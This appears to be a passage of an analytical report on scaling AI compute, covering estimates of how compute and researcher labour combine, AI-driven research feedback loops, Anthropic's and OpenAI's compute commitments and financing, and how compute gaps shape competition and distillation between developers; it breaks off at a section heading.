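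Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures for the same year, it was about nine times training compute. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't change their results, but a ratio that changed over time would. It would distort the second version's results most, because a fixed ratio implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

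The first version's elasticity is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. At 0.89, the inputs are weak complements, and a hundredfold increase in compute yields only about a sevenfold gain. The second version's elasticity stayed near or below zero in every check, but the missing data on research compute affect all of those checks.

Later work has mostly borrowed estimates instead of making new ones. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation for how well AI labour can substitute for human labour across research tasks. That model leaves out compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice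 the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, the research organization Forethought asked what would happen if research labour, rather than compute, suddenly became abundant. It interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, asking them to imagine that each employee of their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company gets additional compute to run the copies.

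| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10x, then about 3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3x, then 5x to 10x |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One pointed out that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more people would only lengthen the queue. They expected larger gains from small experiments, where writing the code often takes more effort than running it. One also mentioned fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), which uses little compute and depends more on talent.

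They disagreed most about how much better the copies could use the same chips. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would give a 5 percent speedup, while researcher 3 expected a tenfold one. Estimates of the speedup from having no bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold. One researcher suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better ones could matter a lot. Another thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could.

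If labour and compute have equal weights in the production function and compute stays constant, 900 times the labour produces twice the research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 30 times at 1 and 240 times at 2. The researchers' estimates mostly fall between twice and 30 times, so they fit an elasticity below 1 better than the 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu found. The comparison is rough, because duplicated work would slow progress at any elasticity. Forethought found these researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fast progress. They gave their estimates before reasoning models and capable coding agents existed.

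### When compute also buys researchers

The worked example kept the number of researchers fixed. A company that can run AI agents as researchers can turn part of its compute into labour. Whitfill and Wu write this as

L = H + A × K/c

where H is human labour, K is the inference compute given to agents, c is the compute needed to run one automated researcher, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents.

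Suppose a developer's compute grows a hundredfold while its staff stays the same, and a quarter of the new total is enough to run agents that do ten times the work of that staff. Experiments then get 75 times the original compute, and research labour grows 11-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, research effort rises 19-fold, compared with twofold when all the compute goes to experiments. Agents make much less difference at an elasticity of 2, where effort rises 36-fold instead of 30-fold, because compute can then more easily make up for a shortage of researchers.

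The example assumes that agents can do every part of a researcher's job. If they can do only some of the tasks, the rest hold everything up. In Tadepalli's model, where α is the share of tasks that AI can perform, even an unlimited number of agents can't raise research effort by more than a factor of

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.61, this limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90 percent. So the last tasks left to humans affect the limit far out of proportion to their number.

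### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In September 2026, both companies published figures on their own use of agents. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, the median comes to about $150,000, as much as many salaries.

OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Running time isn't the same as useful labour, because an agent that takes eight hours over a one-hour job still counts as a full day. In a July statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but its growth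 rate, a doubling about every four weeks, is close to the monthly doubling in usage that Epoch AI found.

OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The increase is consistent with agents speeding up research, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same months, so the company can't tell how much of the increase came from agents. People still had to step in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than measures such as experiments per researcher, as compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the main limits.

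Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90 percent of the work was at least at the next level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

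The six-level scale behind these figures comes from Epoch AI, which also listed more than sixty research tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. To build its index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one copy of Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. The index is therefore self-reported and rated by the company's own model. Anthropic hasn't published the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

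The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. It would gain less if people spent longer checking the results. This seems to be happening with code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

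Direct estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, and most come from the users themselves. Cunningham's team cites a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham's team thinks is very likely too high. One reason to distrust such reports is that an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made software engineers less productive.

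### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better models help researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms go into still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points from better algorithms

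Progress keeps accelerating if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research, the capability gained from better algorithms, and the research effort gained from more capable models. The paper sets the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From data on many models, it estimates that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the second quantity 6.5. A one-point gain would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

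Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right and there was no gain before that release, each point added about 9 percent. That is below the threshold for a loop that sustains itself, and the more modest gains in METR's survey would put it lower. But a loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up research. At 9 percent a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so every 1 percent of progress leads to another 0.56 percent, which leads to another 0.3 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent.

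The threshold depends heavily on the other two inputs. Cunningham's team uses a threefold annual improvement in algorithms but also cites a newer estimate of tenfold. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough. But the figure of 6.5 may be too high. It matches the gain from extra compute in Meta's Llama 2 models, but the gain in the Llama 3.1 family was about half as large, which would raise the threshold to 29 percent. Because of this uncertainty, the calculation is weak evidence that the loop falls short today, and Cunningham's team expects the loop to get stronger as models improve.

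Tadepalli argues that progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff only if AI learns new research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it falls quickly enough. If agents needed less compute but learned no new tasks, they would still have to wait for people to do the rest of the work, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same chips over more and more work.

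Each condition holds if its return is above 1. Tadepalli puts the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52, and the return on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

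The capability estimate may be too optimistic. It rests on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with 50 percent success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli assumes that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still required people. Human-only work would then shrink by about 72 percent in six months. On Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude doesn't lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August. At that rate, the return on capability would be about 0.8, which is too low. The two measures define automation differently, and progress may be slower in the first months than later, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the estimate of 3.45.

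A developer whose compute keeps growing doesn't need to meet these conditions for its research to speed up. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency gains let the same chips do about 2.5 times as much research work each year. If the developer also has four times as many chips for its agents, the agents can do about ten times as much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. It also finds that when companies share improvements, their combined research can become self-amplifying even if no single company's is.

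## Buying the increase: contracts, finance and physical limits

A developer that wants four times the compute next year has to order most of it now. Suppliers want contracts that run for five or ten years, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. The developer still owes the money if customers spend less than it expected.

### From a forecast to working chips

Because Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, its orders in November 2026 depend on a guess about what customers and researchers will want in late 2027 or early 2028. After it places an order, someone has to find a site with permits and a large power connection, put up a building, and buy and install the chips.

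Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such purchase. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Lenders committed another $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release this money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expected them to have released about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, which would leave about 30 percent of the money for chips unspent some 20 months after the announcement.

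Installing the chips is usually quick by comparison. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

Power and construction take the longest, so Anthropic looks for places where someone has already done part of the work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* describes Anthropic's deals with former cryptocurrency miners, who already have land and electricity, and its talks about converting old coal plants. Anthropic first lowered its minimum site size to 200 megawatts and later became open to 50-megawatt sites, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the grid. In upstate New York, its builder was competing with a new football stadium for electricians and had to bring in more expensive ones from elsewhere. Colossus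 1 was attractive because a data center that already runs is the fastest purchase.

### Too little or too much

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei described Anthropic's future compute needs as a "cone of uncertainty", according to The Indian Express. The company's revenue had grown tenfold that year, and Amodei has said it planned its capacity for tenfold growth. In the first quarter of 2026, annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, a pace Epoch AI estimates at about 80-fold a year.

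Growing tenfold in a year means growing 1.8-fold each quarter, and growing 80-fold means tripling each quarter. If demand for compute follows revenue, a company that plans for tenfold growth and gets 80-fold will be about 40 percent short of the compute it needs after one quarter. But revenue growth soon slowed to 144 percent in the second quarter, or about 35-fold a year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and then to the third quarter's 4.6-fold annual pace. A company that ordered compute 18 months ahead for tenfold annual growth and got 4.6-fold would end up with about three times the capacity it needed.

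Inventory theory has a rule for this kind of bet. A company should keep adding capacity until

probability that demand is below capacity = u / (u + o)

where u is the profit lost on each unit of missing capacity and o is the loss on each unused unit. In the first half of 2026, a dollar of Anthropic's serving compute brought in $6.84. A missing dollar of capacity therefore cost the company about $5.84 and an unused one cost it $1, which makes the right-hand side 85 percent. By this rule Anthropic should have bought so much that it would have had chips to spare in 85 percent of possible futures.

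The rule recommends buying too much capacity for two reasons. First, a company that runs short can sometimes rent extra chips at short notice. If they cost twice the long-term price, u is $1 instead of $5.84, and the company only needs enough capacity to meet demand in half of the possible futures. Second, the rule treats a $50 billion loss as ten times as bad as a $5 billion one, when the larger loss might end the company. However, researchers can use chips that customers don't need, which is a reason to buy more.

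Anthropic has tried both ways of coping with a shortage. In late 2025 it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought the $5 billion of short-term compute. The markup is not public, but if it was 50 percent, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion, three times the quarter's operating loss.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments on November 2, nearly all of them for compute. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the company's November 10 filing. The table uses the due dates in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

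| Due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. The contracts therefore commit it to roughly tripling that amount by the end of the decade, far short of another hundredfold increase. It will presumably sign more, and the total leaves out some deals it has already made. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts these deals, which are mostly for Google's chips and have no fixed price yet, at $150 billion to $175 billion.

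According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, came from contracts that could already be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, a building or regulatory approval. The payments due soonest were the firmest, and only $4.3 billion of the first year's $69.8 billion was in this group. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives a similar firm share for an earlier list of six partners, with Anthropic owing about 80 percent of the total whether or not it used the capacity.

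Anthropic's largest contracts have quite different exit terms. The contract terms below come mainly from Tom's Hardware, with some newer amounts from IBTimes UK.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, from 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
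| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale misses its targets; pays only for delivered capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can now cancel $34.9 billion |

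The Amazon deal is a minimum purchase commitment, a contract that requires a developer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it used $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would owe another $30 billion for services it had not used.

By contrast, Anthropic could leave the SpaceXAI deal by mid-2027. The deal costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute spending in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI can cancel too. The flexibility protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceXAI withdraw the capacity when chips are scarce.

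Contracted capacity can fail to appear. Lambda didn't secure the lease on a facility in time, so either it or Anthropic can now end most of their agreement. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that neither has given notice and that Anthropic doesn't currently intend to.

### Who lends the money

Anthropic used to rent nearly all its computing as a finished cloud service. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it now also obtains chips itself and installs them in data centers that partners build and run. An analysis in Hindustan Times (2026) argues that this should help control operating costs but will absorb much of the cash the company would otherwise generate. The strategy also commits Anthropic to paying for particular chips for five years, even if better ones come out after two.

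In the $34.5 billion TPU purchase, the company that buys the chips owes money to three groups of lenders. Two senior groups, owed $6 billion and $24 billion, are paid before a junior group owed $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which profits from selling the equipment, guarantees the senior debt. If Anthropic stopped paying while the full amount was outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would receive that $20 billion and Broadcom would pay them the missing $10 billion. The junior lenders would lose everything. They charge 8.5 percent for this risk, while the larger senior group charges 5.75 percent. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI cautions that this difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the senior lenders are also paid first.

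A second deal, for $63 billion, followed in October 2026. It was almost twice as large as the first, and lenders took on more of the risk. Broadcom covers only the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

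A slump in demand for AI could weaken these guarantees just when lenders need them, because it could leave Anthropic unable to pay, reduce Broadcom's own sales and lower the resale value of the chips at the same time. UA.News quotes a credit analyst who thinks TPUs would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers use them. It also quotes Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who warns that supplier guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system.

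### Revenue targets and the stock-market listing

Some of Anthropic's funding gets more expensive if its revenue falls short. Under a deal from March 2026, it can cover up to $42 billion of Broadcom rent by issuing convertible notes, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. At 9 percent, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.54 billion in five years. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the same note would grow to $1.84 billion. Broadcom could then also convert at 85 percent of the market price, which turns each $1 billion of debt into shares worth about $1.18 billion. Rijo adds that Google can likewise tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

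Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, with the rest going to existing shareholders. A private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). So nearly a quarter of the combined $107 billion came from companies that sell or manufacture the computing Anthropic is buying.

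Including its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, Anthropic would have about $237 billion. Its commitments through 2030 average $106 billion a year. Tom's Hardware got a similar figure, $103 billion, by spreading the five largest contracts over their terms. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and 19 percent went to sales, marketing and cloud partners, as in the first half of 2026, about $55 billion a year would be left for compute. The shortfall would use up the $237 billion in less than five years, even before salaries.

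Anthropic needs revenue of about $131 billion a year, nearly twice its third-quarter rate, to cover those commitments. It would get there within six months if revenue kept growing 47 percent a quarter, but would take more than three and a half years at 20 percent a year. A developer in this position can't easily accept slow growth, even if its existing business is profitable. Anthropic's founders write in the prospectus that their spending "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", and justify it by the exponential trajectory they expect from AI.

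Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The share price still affects what Anthropic can buy, because at a lower price it must sell more of the company to raise the same amount. The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50, and had fallen to $82.79 by November 25.

### Whether another hundredfold increase is planned

OpenAI has come closest to announcing a hundredfold increase in compute. In an April 2026 memo to investors, sent as it competed with Anthropic for compute and funding, it said it aims to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is about 16 times the power, but the increase in compute also depends on how much more computing each watt can do by then.

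| Yearly improvement in computing per watt | Increase in computing by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 16x |
| 1.2x | 39x |
| 1.34x | 68x |
| 1.45x | 101x |

OpenAI's fleet improved by about 1.34x a year between 2023 and 2025, so 68-fold is a reasonable central estimate. It assumes that all 30 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030, that both power figures measure the same thing, and that the whole fleet, including its older chips, keeps improving at that rate. If OpenAI reached 30 gigawatts at the start of 2030, there would be one less year of improvement and the increase would be about 51-fold.

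A 68-fold increase over five years is 2.3-fold a year, far below OpenAI's recent fourfold growth. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, which uses 12 gigawatts by the end of that year as an example. On that path, growth in computing would slow from about 3.4-fold a year through 2027 to 1.8-fold a year after that. OpenAI may raise its target, but the current one already implies a slowdown. At the average pace of 2.3-fold a year, computing would reach a hundredfold increase in mid-2031.

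Anthropic hasn't published a comparable target. The Indian Express reports that the company is expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. Growing from an estimated 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 7 gigawatts would be a fivefold increase in power, or about a ninefold increase in computing if Anthropic's chips improve as quickly as OpenAI's. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026, which now look too high for Anthropic.

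The buildings in Anthropic's project cost about $10.6 billion a gigawatt and the chips nearly $35 billion a gigawatt. At those prices, OpenAI's plan for another 28 gigawatts would cost roughly $1.3 trillion.

### When the leading developers run out of headroom

So far OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's supply, because other companies use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, then

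share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's supply would double to about 40 percent in 2.5 years, reach about 52 percent after 3.3 years, when they complete their first hundredfold increase, and pass 80 percent within five. It would reach 100 percent after 5.6 years, which can't happen in practice because other companies also need chips. A second hundredfold increase would take until year 6.6, by which time they would need more than the world's entire supply.

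The five largest developers could not all increase their compute a hundredfold in 3.3 years. Epoch AI thinks they had somewhat less than half of the world's compute. If they had 45 percent, they would need 117 percent of the compute the world would have by then.

Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers can grow only as fast as total supply. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70 percent a year, and chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The next table shows how long the world's stock would take to grow a hundredfold at different rates of spending. It starts from a year in which the stock tripled, as it did in 2025, and assumes that no chips wear out.

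| Growth in spending per year | Years until the world's stock grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6 |
| 1.7x | 5.6 |
| 2x | 4.7 |
| 3.1x | 3.4 |

Even with flat spending, the stock of compute would almost double in the first year. But to sustain fourfold annual growth in the long run, spending would have to about triple every year. It would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

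### Power, chips and memory

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry faces a huge shortage of power and labor. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would be enough to power about 24 million average American homes. The power a developer needs also depends on how quickly it expands, because a slower expansion can use more efficient chips. If chips become 1.34x as efficient each year, a hundredfold increase from OpenAI's 2025 capacity would take about 44 gigawatts if spread over five years and about 72 gigawatts if finished in 3.3 years.

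Small sites help a developer get started sooner, but it needs many of them. Adding 3.5 gigawatts in a year, as Anthropic plans for 2027, would take 70 sites of 50 megawatts or about 12 the size of those in the Fluidstack project. Each site needs its own grid connection, and the rules for connecting are changing. In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to use less power during peak demand. These promises may reduce local opposition, but they don't speed up the delivery of transformers or the construction of power lines.

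The computing power of chips sold worldwide has kept rising, by about 2.5-fold a year. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory used with them. New factories take years to build, so these suppliers have to guess at demand even further ahead than the developers do. A memory shortage would hurt AI agents especially. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listed risks include shortages of chips and data center equipment and delays in connecting to power.

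### Whether money will run out first

Epoch AI argues that finance probably won't be the first limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a project that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, and Broadcom did not guarantee $4.5 billion of the lending. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts for several developers by 2028. The October deal and the stock-market listing came after Epoch AI's analysis and support its case. In the listing, Anthropic sold more shares than it had first planned, at a price above its original range.

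Anthropic filed for its IPO during a selloff in technology stocks. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes investors who were starting to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off quickly enough, as borrowing costs rose. Anthropic was also competing for money with Meta, which was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, and SpaceX, which was arranging a $40 billion deal to lease chips. The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the buildout, so it will be hard for them to keep increasing spending by 70 percent a year without borrowing more. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

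Through 2027, power and construction look like tighter limits than money, because the largest developers have already raised much of what they need but are still looking for sites. After that, money probably becomes a tighter limit. Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside lenders, so a rise in borrowing costs could delay or reduce Anthropic's capacity even while the company has plenty of cash. Lenders who financed one gigawatt on a supplier's guarantee will need much stronger evidence of revenue before they finance thirty gigawatts.

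## Competition when all or only some developers get more compute

A developer's gain from a hundredfold increase in compute depends partly on who else gets one. If every developer does, all their models improve, but their ranking may not change. If the increase goes only to the leaders, or to a single company, the others have to make up a far larger difference with better ideas or by copying.

### Three ways to share out the increase

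Suppose two leading developers have equal compute and a smaller one has a tenth as much. In Meta's Llama families, models trained with a hundred times the compute scored about 16 to 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that rate, a tenfold difference corresponds to about 8 to 15 points. The table applies this rate to three cases. It doesn't account for what the developers learn from each other, and the rate may not hold across a thousandfold difference.

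| Who gets 100 times the compute | Leader's compute relative to the other leader | Leader's compute relative to the smaller developer | ECI gap to the smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1x | 10x | 8 to 15 points |
| Both leaders | 1x | 1,000x | 24 to 45 points |
| One leader | 100x | 1,000x | 24 to 45 points |

The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, the smaller developer is 7 to 13 months behind if everyone gets the increase, and roughly two to three years behind if it does not get it. A leader that does not get the increase falls one to two years behind an equally strong rival that does.

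If everyone's compute grows, developers have far more tokens to sell. How far prices then fall depends on ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by 1 percent. If ε is constant, developers have to cut the price by a factor of 100^(1/ε) to sell a hundred times as many tokens. At ε = 1, the price falls a hundredfold and revenue doesn't grow. At ε = 2, the price falls tenfold and revenue grows tenfold. Better models would also raise demand at any price. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would slow or prevent the fall in prices.

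The smaller developer would have ten times the compute the leaders have today. It and many newcomers could build models as good as today's best and sell them cheaply. Reaching the new frontier would be no easier, because the leaders' training runs would have grown too. The smaller developer would have about as much reason to copy the leaders as it has now.

If only the two leaders get the increase, they still compete with each other at the frontier, while everyone else competes for work that older models can do. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already hold down prices for that work. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost roughly 90 percent less.

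New developers would find it harder to reach the frontier. Elon Musk said in November that rents are rising for large connected clusters and falling for allocations of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. Musk's company rents out large clusters, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, it's becoming cheaper to start a small AI company and more expensive to start a frontier one. Smaller developers would also gain more from copying the leaders' models as the gap widened. The leaders could prevent this by keeping their best models private, but each would risk losing customers to the other.

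If only one company gets the increase, it doesn't face that risk and could charge nearly the full value of its lead. For example, if a rival's model does a job for $10 but its mistakes take $50 of work to correct, the company could charge almost $60 for a model that needs no corrections. It could also reserve its best model for its own researchers. Rivals would then have more reason to copy that model but fewer ways to do so, although they could still hire away the company's staff.

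### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies this far behind in compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the leader, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both double their efficiency.

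A shortage of compute can push a company toward efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Smaller training runs also waste less money when a risky idea fails. But researchers need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some methods save more on larger runs. The leading companies also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to keep innovating faster.

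A company that replicates a system doesn't have to find out for itself which ideas work. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in less than seven months. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute. It scored about 80 on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several companies likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

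Even a company that knows exactly what to copy needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Companies that are behind usually don't know exactly what to copy, which is one reason MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders can also copy smaller companies, especially those that publish their models.

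The third route, distilling a competitor's model, needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude may have yielded 100 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $1.5 million, about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025.

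Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest student scored 84 percent, compared with R1's 97, so a narrow test can make a distilled model look better than it is. A company that distills still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

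Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation narrowed the gap by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold and a thousandfold one to 250-fold. At the rate in the table above, a factor of four in compute corresponds to 5 to 9 points. That is more than half of the smaller developer's gap if everyone gets the increase, but only a fifth if just the leaders do.

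Chinese developers could be among those that don't get the extra compute. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, while American companies are building data centers with millions of them. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, although Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. After that, the gap depends on China's own chip production. The leaders can also use more copies of better models in their research, so their lead in capability could grow even if the compute gap doesn't.

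### How far open-weight models lag

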